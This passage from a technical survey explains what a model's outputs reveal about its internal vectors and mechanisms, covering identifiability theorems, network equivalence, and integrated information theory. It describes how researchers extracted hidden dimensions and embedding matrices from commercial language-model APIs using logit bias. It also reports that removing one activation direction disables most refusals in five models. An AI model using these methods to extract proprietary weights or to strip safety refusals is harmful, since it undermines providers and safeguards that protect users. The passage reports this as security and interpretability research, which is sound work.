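Let A be any invertible M-by-M matrix. Replace each context vector f with Af and each word vector g with (A⁻¹)ᵀg, the inverse transpose of A times g. The scores don't change, because

(Af)·((A⁻¹)ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀg = f·g.

Suppose the context vector is (1, 1) and two words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If A doubles the first entry of a context vector and halves the second, the word vectors change in the opposite way, becoming (1/2, 0) and (0, 2).

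| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Context vector f | (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
| Word vector g₁ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Word vector g₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Scores of the two words | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Cosine of the angle between f and g₁ | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Cosine of the angle between f and g₂ | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Behaviour doesn't determine the angles or distances between a model's vectors. Someone who measured angles in the second model might conclude that the context has much more to do with the first word than the second, although the model gives both words the same probability. Angles between context vectors change too. A second context vector (1, −1) is at right angles to (1, 1), but after the change the two are only about 28° apart.

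Adding the same vector to every word vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the scores for a given text by the same amount and the softmax cancels that shift. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between word vectors.

A wider set of experiments can detect this shift in the scores. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, use the fact that computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. If users can add a chosen amount to a word's score and see which word the model then picks, they can work out the size of the original scores from the rounding. Under stated assumptions about the arithmetic and the range of the scores, 52 queries are enough to recover two scores exactly. The method can distinguish two sets of scores that give identical probabilities, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity due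 to A.

### Linear identifiability

In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove that, under a condition described below, two models of this form with identical probabilities must have context vectors related by an invertible linear map. The proof is short. Choose a reference word y₀ and compare its probability with that of another word y. The sum in the softmax cancels, which leaves

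log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x).

If a second model with vectors f′ and g′ has the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both. Take M words and make the differences g(y) − g(y₀) the rows of a matrix D, with D′ for the second model. Then D f(x) = D′ f′(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

f(x) = D⁻¹D′ f′(x).

The matrix D⁻¹D′ doesn't depend on the text, so a single linear map relates the two models' vectors for every text.

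Roeder and colleagues call their requirement the diversity condition. It requires M differences between word vectors that point in independent directions, so that D is invertible. This takes at least M + 1 words, and language models usually have far more. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 and vectors with 768 to 1,600 entries, depending on its size. The smile detector described earlier does not meet the condition, because it has 512 numbers in its representation and only two possible answers.

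The theorem leaves much less ambiguity than the general argument about encodings and readouts, in which A could scramble the states in any reversible way. This is because a model in the candidate class has to read its context vector with dot products, which can undo a linear change but generally not a nonlinear one. The class does not restrict how the model computes f, so the two models can have different numbers of layers or entirely different architectures. The remaining ambiguity is the same kind as in colour matching, but with M dimensions instead of three.

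Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop the diversity condition in *All or None*. Suppose the third entry of every word vector is zero. The third entry of the context vector then has no effect on any score, so it could contain anything, like the idle unit in the adding network. They prove that if two models have identical probabilities, a linear map still relates the parts of their vectors that affect the scores, even if the models have different values of M. Those parts have the same number of dimensions in both models, so behaviour determines that number.

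Behaviour also determines whether a linear probe can read a variable from the parts of the context vector that affect the scores. If a probe calculates w·f(x) in one model, a probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw calculates the same number from Af(x) in an equivalent model. Such a property therefore holds either in every equivalent model or in none, as the title *All or None* suggests.

Parallel differences are another example. Researchers have noticed that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Linear maps keep parallel lines parallel, and Marconato and colleagues give the matching pattern in the probabilities. If the differences are parallel in the dimensions that affect the scores, then

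log [p(easy | x) / p(easiest | x)] = β log [p(lucky | x) / p(luckiest | x)]

for every text x, with the same nonzero number β, and the converse also holds. A tester with access to the probabilities could look for this pattern without seeing a single vector.

A linear map can change which word vector is nearest to a given one and spread information from one unit over many. Even if one unit of a model's context vector responds only to French text, an equivalent model might have no such unit. A linear probe would work equally well on both models.

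Real models never assign exactly the same probabilities, so Roeder and colleagues also checked whether trained models have vectors that are close to linearly related. They ran about 2,000 sentences through the four sizes of GPT-2 and measured how well linear maps could align the models' vectors. The last layers aligned more closely than any of three earlier layers. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because the four models differ in width and in their predictions. In experiments with image networks, separately trained networks were more linearly similar when they were larger or had more training data.

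### Nearly equal probabilities

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have almost equal probabilities, as measured in the usual way by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, without having almost linearly related vectors. KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each label, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Labels to which the first model gives very low probability therefore hardly affect the result.

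A small classifier illustrates the proof. It sorts photographs into cats, dogs, trucks and ships using vectors with two entries. The four label vectors have length ρ and point north, east, south and west. Each photograph's vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the correct label. In one model, the order around the compass is cat, dog, truck, ship. A second model swaps the dog and truck labels, along with the vectors for their photographs.

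For a photograph of a cat, both models give "cat" the score ρ and "ship" the score 0. The first model gives "dog" 0 and "truck" −ρ, while the second gives "dog" −ρ and "truck" 0. Increasing ρ makes both models more confident without changing any photograph's vector.

| ρ | Probability of "cat" (both models) | Probability of "dog", first model | Probability of "dog", second model | KL divergence |
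|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.045 | 0.0022 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.0025 | 0.000006 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 | 0.00045 |

The KL divergence approaches zero, but no linear map relates the two sets of vectors. In the first model, the vectors for cats and trucks point in opposite directions, and a linear map would keep them opposite. In the second model, they are at right angles.

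The models can be distinguished by the probabilities they assign to labels that neither would choose. With ρ = 10, someone who could only sample answers for the cat photograph would need about 500 million samples from the second model to expect to see "dog" once. Reading the logarithms of all the probabilities would reveal the difference immediately.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of models built this way. As the label vectors grew from length 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001. This measure is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of vectors and near 0 when they have no linear relation.

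They then looked for the same effect in trained networks, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The networks used vectors with only two entries, so each category's cluster could be plotted on a page. In one training run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two networks performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their canonical correlation was only 0.55.

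This shows that training can rearrange clusters as the proof does. It does not show that networks with nearly equal probabilities end up with different vectors, because these two networks made quite different predictions. Their overall scores were similar, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is large. Fitting ten categories into two dimensions also forces some of them to be neighbours arbitrarily, which would be less necessary in a network with more dimensions.

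### A stricter measure of closeness

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance that does guarantee similar vectors. It compares the logarithms of the models' probabilities, scaled by how much they vary, and takes the largest discrepancy over a chosen set of inputs and labels, so an unlikely label can count as much as a likely one. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of the difference between the models' vectors is at most 2Mε. This guarantee is very weak for a large model. With M = 4,096, it is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012. Even the CIFAR-10 networks, with M = 2, were too far apart for it to apply.

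In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar vectors. The researchers trained networks with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units, from twenty random starting points per width, and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. Both the average difference between networks and its variation fell as width increased. The final vectors always had two entries, so the result is about the size of the network that computes f, not the value of M. It gives some reason to expect large models to be more alike than the proof requires, but the task was only to classify points in a plane.

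A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler measure called logit distance, which is the root-mean-square difference between the models' score vectors after shifting each to average zero. A small logit distance also guarantees that a nearly linear map relates the models' internal vectors. In the compass example, the logit distance equals √2ρ, so it increases as the KL divergence shrinks.

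A small enough KL divergence limits the logit distance if no label's probability is too close to zero, but the divergence must be very small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the least likely word has a probability of at most 1/100,000. Even at that maximum, the paper's inequality guarantees a logit distance below 1 only if the KL divergence is below about 0.00000002.

In the follow-up, researchers trained a "teacher" network on artificial bird images to recognise 33 kinds of bird and 33 attributes, such as crest colour. They then trained "student" networks to copy the teacher's predictions of the kind of bird, without teaching them the attributes, and tested whether a linear probe (a simple classifier) could read the attributes from each network's vectors.

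| Network | Accuracy on kinds of bird | Accuracy of attributes read from the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student trained to reduce KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Students trained to match scores (two versions) | 0.92 | 0.75 and 0.72 |

Chance level for the attributes is about 0.03. Linear readability almost disappeared in a student that identified birds slightly better than its teacher. Exact equality of probabilities would have preserved it. However, the students trained on scores also ended up with lower KL divergence from the teacher, so some of the drop in readability may be due to the KL student copying the teacher less well. The researchers have not yet repeated the experiment on language models.

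### Counting dimensions from outside

Although behaviour leaves the directions of the vectors open, it can reveal how many dimensions they have. Suppose the vectors have two entries and the vocabulary has four words, with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three contexts give these scores:

| Context vector | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
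| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The third row equals the first plus twice the second. The row for any new context will also be a combination of the first two, because two numbers determine each row. The table's rank, which is its number of independent rows, is therefore 2. In general, the rank can't exceed M, and it equals M if the context vectors and the word vectors both span all M dimensions.

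In 2024, two groups used this to measure the width of commercial models' final hidden layer. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first had to recover the scores, because OpenAI's interface returned only the logarithms of the five highest probabilities. But it also let users add a bias B to any word's score. A large bias pushed word i into the top five next to a reference word R. If ℓ stands for the reported logarithms, the difference between the original scores is

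ℓ_i − ℓ_R − B.

The researchers repeated this for other words and prompts to fill in the table. Rounding errors keep any row from being an exact combination of the others, so they counted only the directions in which the table varied by much more than rounding could explain.

The counts were within one or two of the true width for five of the six open models they tested, including the largest, for which the count was 8,192. They also found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's ada and babbage models, which OpenAI confirmed. For under $20, they recovered the whole matrix of word vectors for both models, up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix, as expected from the algebra above.

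The exception among the open models was the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768 but gave a count of 757. That count was correct, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. A provider could also deliberately inflate the count. Carlini and colleagues made the same model look 1,024 wide by adding dimensions filled with weak random noise. The method measures the number of dimensions that affect the scores, which equals the nominal width only if the model uses all of its dimensions and nobody has added any.

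In the other study, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and got a count between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are often powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the count. The guess is reasonable, but it relies on what other designers do, and some LLaMA models have widths that are not powers of two, such as 5,120 and 6,656. Carlini and colleagues also measured the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, and OpenAI confirmed their figure but asked them not to publish it.

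Knowing a model's architecture can reduce the ambiguity in the recovered matrix. Many models rescale their context vectors in the final layer so that they lie on a sphere. As *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains, the scores then lie on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and a tester can use its shape to work out how to undo the stretching. This leaves only rotations and reflections, which preserve angles and distances. The two-word example above depended on A being free to stretch the vectors, so a tester who knows about the rescaling can determine some of the geometry that the probabilities alone leave open.

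After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the method harder or more expensive to use. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now show only the probability of the word the model produced and no longer accept biases. But *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) notes that some hosted services still document the bias setting.

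Ellis and colleagues worked within the tighter limits by sampling repeatedly from unusual prompts until the same set of words had appeared after each one. Across 32 open models, their estimates of the width had an average error of 23%, and four were exactly right. They also used response times to estimate the number of layers, with an average error of about 53% for models with more than three billion parameters. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, so it is much less practical than the 2024 attacks.

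### Earlier layers

All these results concern only the last context vector and the word vectors. The theorem depends on the dot product that connects these vectors to the probabilities, and no formula that simple connects an earlier layer to the output. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to layers before the final one.

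The arrangement of the final vectors can still provide a clue about the layer before. If a model passes its information through a single number and then maps that number onto a curve, the final vectors may span many dimensions even though one number determines each of them. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* proposes detecting such a bottleneck by measuring the dimension of the curve itself, which would be one. This measurement would not show how the model calculated the number, and two models with identical final vectors can use different circuits to produce them.

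## Networks with the same outputs and different mechanisms

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out every set of weights that lets a two-layer linear network, the simplest kind of network with a hidden layer, solve a given task. Nobody can list all the ways a large language model could compute its final vectors.

Such a network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W1 to get its hidden state, then multiplies the hidden state by a second matrix W2 to get its output:

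h = W1x,  y = W2h = W2W1x.

Like the readouts discussed earlier, W2 can undo any invertible change to W1 and discard whatever is irrelevant to the task. It can also make irrelevant parts of the hidden state cancel out. If the training inputs never vary in some direction, the weights for that direction don't affect how well the network fits the training data.

These freedoms allow almost any hidden states. For a network that had to link items to their positions in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that solved the task perfectly and arranged the items' hidden states in the shape of an elephant.

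### Task-specific and task-agnostic solutions

Braun and colleagues compare hidden states using a table of similarities, in which the entry for two inputs is the dot product of their hidden states. The training data completely determine this table in a task-specific solution, but in a task-agnostic solution, such as the elephant, the table depends on which of the many possible sets of weights the network has.

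One type of task-specific solution has the smallest sum of squared weights, and another has the smallest hidden states and readout weights. Within either type, the hidden states of two networks can differ only by a rotation or reflection. In the hierarchy task, networks of the second type have similar hidden states for items close together in the hierarchy.

A network that generalises well can still have task-agnostic weights. Its error on new inputs depends only on the product W2W1, and task-agnostic weights can give the product that minimises this error.

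Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't guarantee one either. If every input has random noise of variance σ² added to it, the expected loss is

(σ²/2)‖W2W1‖² + a constant,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A demand for robustness therefore favours networks with a small product, but it leaves the hidden layer as free as before.

Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is proportional to

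‖W1X‖² + ‖W2‖² + a constant,

where the columns of X are the training inputs, so that W1X lists all the hidden states. The two layers now contribute separately, and only the solutions with the smallest hidden states and readout weights minimise the loss. All of these are task-specific.

A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows why. Let its weights be u and v, with uv = 1, so that it outputs whatever it receives. An error in the input passes straight through, whatever u and v are. But if the weights have errors ε₁ and ε₂, the network multiplies its input by

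(u + ε₁)(v + ε₂) = 1 + uε₂ + vε₁ + ε₁ε₂.

If both errors have a small variance σ², the average squared error for an input of 1 is about σ²(u² + v²). That is 2σ² when both weights are 1, and about 100σ² when they are 10 and 0.1. For the adding networks, with independent inputs of variance 1, the same calculation gives 4σ² for the one-unit adder and 6σ² for each of the others. Weight noise therefore causes less error in the one-unit adder, which discards the difference.

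A black-box test can't measure this kind of robustness, because the tester would have to disturb the weights. The result still gives a reason to narrow the candidate class. Connections in a brain fluctuate, and some training methods keep a network's weights small, which has a similar effect. Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressures could explain why brains and separately trained networks often have similar representations. The training process might also narrow the class. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) describes an idealised linear model in which training perfectly aligns different networks' representations. In either case, an investigator needs evidence that the system came from such a process, and its outputs don't provide that evidence.

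The freedom in the hidden layer also affects how recordings should be interpreted. Braun and colleagues let a network's weights drift at random among solutions with the same outputs. A linear decoder trained on the initial hidden states soon stopped working. Neuroscientists have found that the brain activity associated with a stimulus can also drift over time while an animal's perception and behaviour stay stable. The linear networks show that such drift can occur without any change in function, but not that this is what happens in brains.

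In networks with nonlinear units, hidden activations can also change while the predictions for a given set of inputs stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it so that its hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. The network's outputs may still have differed, because its probabilities and its predictions for new images could have changed.

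They also made changes that preserve a ReLU network's outputs exactly, such as adding hidden units that the readout ignores, or splitting a unit into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight. Noise in the weights damaged these enlarged networks more than the originals, as the linear theory would suggest. An ignored unit doesn't affect the output while its outgoing weights are zero, but noise makes them nonzero, so the unit's irrelevant activity reaches the output.

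### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each generate a single image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces an image that shows its output for every input. The activity of each hidden unit can be drawn in the same way.

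One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm then produced the next generation by changing the weights and connections of the parents' networks. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layout but random weights, and trained it until it reproduced the skull. The training used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error.

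The hidden units of the evolved network produce orderly patterns. Left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the left and right sides match only at the output, not in any of the 12 hidden layers. Changing one weight in the evolved network changes the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink, whereas changing a single weight in the trained network distorts the whole picture.

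Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. "Fractured" means that separate parts of the network handle what could be a single piece of information, such as the shape shared by both sides of the face. "Entangled" means that features that ought to be independent affect one another.

Examining individual units could make the trained network look disorderly even if a rotation of its hidden states would reveal an orderly pattern. Kumar and colleagues therefore also plotted the directions in which the activations varied most, and changed the weights in random directions. When the weights changed, the trained network's skull still lost its shape, while the evolved network's skull still changed in recognisable ways. The weight test is more convincing than the plots because it doesn't depend on a choice of axes for the hidden states.

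The outputs may not match perfectly. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up, describes a trained copy of another Picbreeder image, a butterfly, as "nearly identical" to the original. A few slightly different pixels could hardly explain why the hidden layers differ so much, but the two networks are equivalent only to within that error.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models also have fractured representations. One of their examples is GPT-3, a model from 2020. It gave the correct total for some pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three, but was wrong all three times when the question used the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They conclude that it used different algorithms for the two questions. The outputs support a weaker conclusion, that something inside the model differed between the questions and affected the sum. A single adding mechanism could have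 made the same mistake if it received a less reliable signal from the animal words. Kumar and colleagues also point out that such errors can disappear in larger models while the internal disorder remains, and the skull example shows that this is possible.

Networks trained on ordinary tasks usually match each other's outputs less closely than the two skull networks do. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of networks on handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with the same weights but learned the digits 0–4 and 5–9 in opposite orders, then both trained on the same mixture of all ten. In 16 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their internal representations differed measurably. The networks in these pairs also disagreed on about 3% of predictions,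 so they were not behaviourally equivalent.

### A recurrent network and a feed-forward chain

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two networks whose outputs match exactly in a certain kind of experiment. One is recurrent, meaning its units form loops, so a unit's state can later affect that same unit. The other is feed-forward, meaning signals travel in only one direction.

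The recurrent network has four units, each either on or off. At every update, a unit should turn on if an odd number of the other three are on, and off otherwise. The four units follow this rule correctly 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The experimenter sets the starting states of all four units. The input is unit 1's starting state, and the output is its state after two updates.

Without mistakes, the output would equal the input. If the experimenter flips the starting state of unit 2, units 1, 3 and 4 flip at the first update. At the second update, unit 1 reads units 2, 3 and 4. Two of these have flipped, and two flips cancel, so the output does not change. If the experimenter instead flips the starting state of unit 1, units 2, 3 and 4 all flip before unit 1 reads them, so the output flips too.

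With mistakes, the output equals the input if the number of relevant mistakes is even. The chance of this is

½(1 + 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70) = 0.578,

where each factor is twice a unit's reliability minus 1.

In the feed-forward chain, each unit copies the one before it correctly 69.7% of the time. The signal takes two updates to get from unit 1 to unit 3, and arrives unchanged if both copies are right or both are wrong. The chance of that is 0.697² + 0.303² = 0.578. The two networks therefore give the same output probabilities from every starting state.

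He and colleagues then compared the networks' integrated information, written φ. A system's present state limits what its previous state could have been and what its next state can be. To calculate φ, researchers look for the cut between parts of the system that weakens these limits least, and φ is the amount by which that cut weakens them. In a feed-forward chain, the later units send nothing back to the first, so a cut that blocks signals in that direction does no damage and φ is zero. The recurrent network has a φ of 0.28 bits and the chain a φ of 0, so the outputs after two updates can't determine φ.

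The match depends on when the experimenter reads the output. The chance that the output unit is on can differ between the networks by up to 48 percentage points after one update and up to 7 points after three. A black-box test that recorded outputs at several delays would distinguish the two networks.

Matching a longer experiment requires a larger feed-forward network. He and colleagues prove that, for any recurrent network with n units and any number of updates T, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same results after T updates. It has T + 1 layers, each with a copy of all n units. The first layer holds the starting states, and each later layer carries out one update. Matching a four-unit network over two updates therefore takes 12 units. The first layer again receives no input from the other layers, so φ is zero.

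### The unfolding argument

According to integrated information theory, φ measures consciousness, so a recurrent network could be conscious while its feed-forward twin is not. The theory's supporters pointed this out in an earlier statement of the theory, *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. It includes a feed-forward network that behaves like a recurrent one for at least four time steps by using chains of units to pass earlier states along.

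In 2019 Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger and colleagues used such pairs to argue against the theory. They called this the unfolding argument because it unfolds the recurrent network's loops into layers. Scientists learn what people experience mainly from their reports. Reports are outputs, so the feed-forward network would give the same reports as the recurrent one. If the theory counts only one of them as conscious, no report from either could support this. Doerig and colleagues concluded that such theories are either false or outside science. *When philosophical nuance matters* explains that the argument also targets recurrent processing theory, which likewise requires loops in the brain.

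Supporters of integrated information theory accept that systems with different mechanisms can behave identically. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* states that an unconscious feed-forward system could do anything a conscious recurrent system does. The dispute is about whether a scientific theory may distinguish between such systems.

One reply, made in *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, is that the twins match only if both start from the same conditions and run under identical circumstances, and that they tend to diverge once someone intervenes on them. The paper adds that unfolding a brain, even for a few hundred milliseconds, might take more than astronomical resources. The resources needed depend on what the twin has to imitate. In the construction by He and colleagues, the number of units grows only in proportion to the number of updates, but the twin imitates only a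 network that runs undisturbed from its starting state.

He and colleagues reply that a recording can distinguish the two mechanisms, although behaviour can't. In the recurrent network, unit 2 responds to units 1, 3 and 4 together, while in the chain it only copies unit 1. Even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, reading one interior unit after the first update gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network in about 17 trials. Reading all four units gives the same odds in about four trials.

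This shows that claims about mechanism are testable, but it doesn't fully answer Doerig and colleagues. A recording can show that one network has a φ of 0.28 and the other a φ of 0. But concluding that the first is conscious also requires a reason to believe that φ measures consciousness, and the twins' identical reports can't provide one. Similarly, in Palmer's argument about Ann and Ben, knowing everything about two brains isn't enough to know whether red looks the same to both people.

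*When philosophical nuance matters* questions a different step in the argument. Doerig and colleagues favour a functionalist approach, but they appear to describe a system's function only coarsely. A functionalist could count a network's abstract organisation as part of its function, and the twins would then differ in function too.

### The cost of certifying a mechanism

The 17 trials were enough because the experimenter had only two candidates, both fully specified. An investigator usually wants to rule out every mechanism that would make a claim false, which can take far more evidence. He et al. calculate how much evidence this requires.

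Suppose the claim is that some quantity F, such as φ, is greater than a threshold c. A certificate is a rule for deciding after each trial whether to stop and assert the claim. It has error level α if it asserts a false claim with probability at most α, however long the experiment runs.

The cost depends on an information distance D\*. Suppose the true mechanism is θ, and let θ′ be any mechanism that makes the claim false. Each possible experiment a produces its outcomes with probabilities P_θ^a under the true mechanism and P_θ′^a under the false one. If the investigator spends a share w_a of the trials on experiment a, then

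D\*(θ) = max_w inf_θ′ Σ_a w_a KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a),

where KL is the divergence introduced for comparing language models' probabilities. In words, D\* is the average evidence per trial against the false mechanism that is hardest to rule out, when the investigator has chosen the best mix of experiments.

He and colleagues prove that a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

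log(1/α) / D\*

trials, using natural logarithms. If α = 0.05 and D\* = 0.01, this is log(20)/0.01 = 2.996/0.01, or about 300 trials. An error level of 0.05 corresponds to odds of 20 to 1, and each trial contributes only 0.01 towards the logarithm of those odds.

If D\* = 0, no number of trials is enough to certify the claim. In the simplest case, some false mechanism gives every outcome the same probability as the true one does. A certificate depends only on outcomes, so its chance of certifying the claim is the same under both mechanisms. That chance can be at most 5% under the false mechanism, so it is also at most 5% under the true one. The same limit applies if false mechanisms can give outcome probabilities arbitrarily close to those of the true one. For the claim that the recurrent network has a φ above zero, D\* is 0 as long as the investigator sees only the outputs after two updates.

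D\* extends behavioural equivalence to systems that are only nearly equivalent. If an investigator claims that some part of a network can do a job more than 90% of the time, the hardest alternative to rule out is a mechanism that succeeds exactly 90% of the time.

| True success rate | D\* | Minimum average number of trials (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.0102 | 293 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | 1,265 |
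| 91% | 0.0006 | 5,229 |

Halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold makes the claim roughly four times as expensive to certify.

A claim about φ can take many observations to certify even if it is true by a wide margin. φ is the total damage done by whichever cut does the least damage per connection, so a tiny change in one unit can change which cut is used and make φ jump. In a parity network whose four units are all correct about 82% of the time, φ is 1.13 bits, but making one unit very slightly less reliable reduces it to 0.33 bits. Near such a jump, a network that satisfies the claim by a wide margin can be almost indistinguishable from one that doesn't satisfy it. Certifying that φ exceeded 1.004 bits in one four-unit network took about 53,000 observed updates, even though the investigators assumed they knew which units were connected.

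### Attention heads in language models

He and colleagues applied the same method to attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Pythia-160m is a small language model with 144 heads. Its developers trained it ten times with different random starting weights and data orders. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John go to a shop and that John gives a drink to someone, and it has to supply the name "Mary".

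To find out which heads carried the answer, the researchers used a second prompt that repeated the other name, so that the right answer was "John". They replaced some heads' outputs on the first prompt with the same heads' outputs on the second. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if, for more than 90% of prompts, this made the model prefer the second prompt's answer.

A single head was sufficient in one training run, while the smallest sufficient set found in another had five. The search in the second run covered every pair of heads but not every set of three or four, so a smaller sufficient set might exist. The two models were not behaviourally equivalent, with accuracies of 99% and 97%, but neither figure would have shown how many heads carried the answer.

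The mechanism also changed during training, while accuracy changed little. In the run the researchers followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same period, the share of prompts for which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

For larger models, He and colleagues wrote down each claim and the number of interventions they expected it to require before testing it. They used three tasks and seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Each claim stated that some set of at most k heads was sufficient at a given threshold. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims.

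The usual practice of estimating a success rate from one batch of prompts is less reliable. In tests on GPT-2 models, estimates from 100 prompts led to the wrong conclusion 38% of the time when a claim was false by half a percentage point.

Showing that a set of heads is sufficient takes far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller set is. In a model with half a billion parameters that had to recall capital cities, it took 100 interventions to certify that three heads were enough. Certifying that no pair was enough took about 114,000, because that meant ruling out every pair.

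The method also works for other parts of a model's mechanism. He and colleagues tested five models that refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests. Using 120 to 200 interventions per model, they certified that removing a single direction from the activations would stop most refusals, which they could not have learned by counting refusals. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of harmful requests.

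### What white-box access leaves open

One internal reading can distinguish the recurrent network from the chain. But researchers often have only partial access to a system's internals, and a partial recording can be as uninformative about its mechanism as the outputs.

Suppose an experimenter sets the state of a four-unit parity network and records three of the units after one update. The fourth unit's reliability affects only its own next state, so it doesn't affect the recording, but φ depends on it. If the three recorded units are each correct about 82% of the time, the same recordings are compatible with values of φ from 0 to 1.13 bits. The highest value requires an exact tie between all four units, but φ was also substantially uncertain without one. In every configuration that He and colleagues examined, any valid 95% interval for φ had to be at least 0.30 bits wide on average, however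 many trials it used.

Recording for longer can help when one unit is hidden, but not always when two are. In a five-unit parity network, the recordings depend on the two hidden units only through the product of their fidelities. A unit's fidelity is 1 if it never makes a mistake and 0 if it behaves like a coin toss. Fidelities of 0.4 and 0.8 give the same recordings as 0.5 and 0.64, because both products are 0.32. An experimenter can tell these networks apart by setting one of the hidden units directly and recording what the others do afterwards.

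Even complete access to a network doesn't guarantee a unique explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They could see and change every weight and activation. They looked for an algorithm made of logic gates that explained how the network computed XOR.

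More than one algorithm can compute XOR. A system could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85 perfect ones. They then looked for ways to label each unit in a circuit with a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found about 536 consistent labellings per circuit on average.

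A made-up unit shows how the same activations can fit several labels. To read the unit as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off and count activations above it as 1.

| Inputs | Activation | Cut-off 0.2 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Label | | "or" | "first input" | "and" |

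The activations give no reason to choose one of the three cut-offs over another. Looking at later units can rule out some labels, because the gates have to combine into XOR, but many combinations remained possible in the trained network.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for groups of units that responded to interventions exactly as an algorithm's variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. An intervention test can therefore support two incompatible accounts of the same network.

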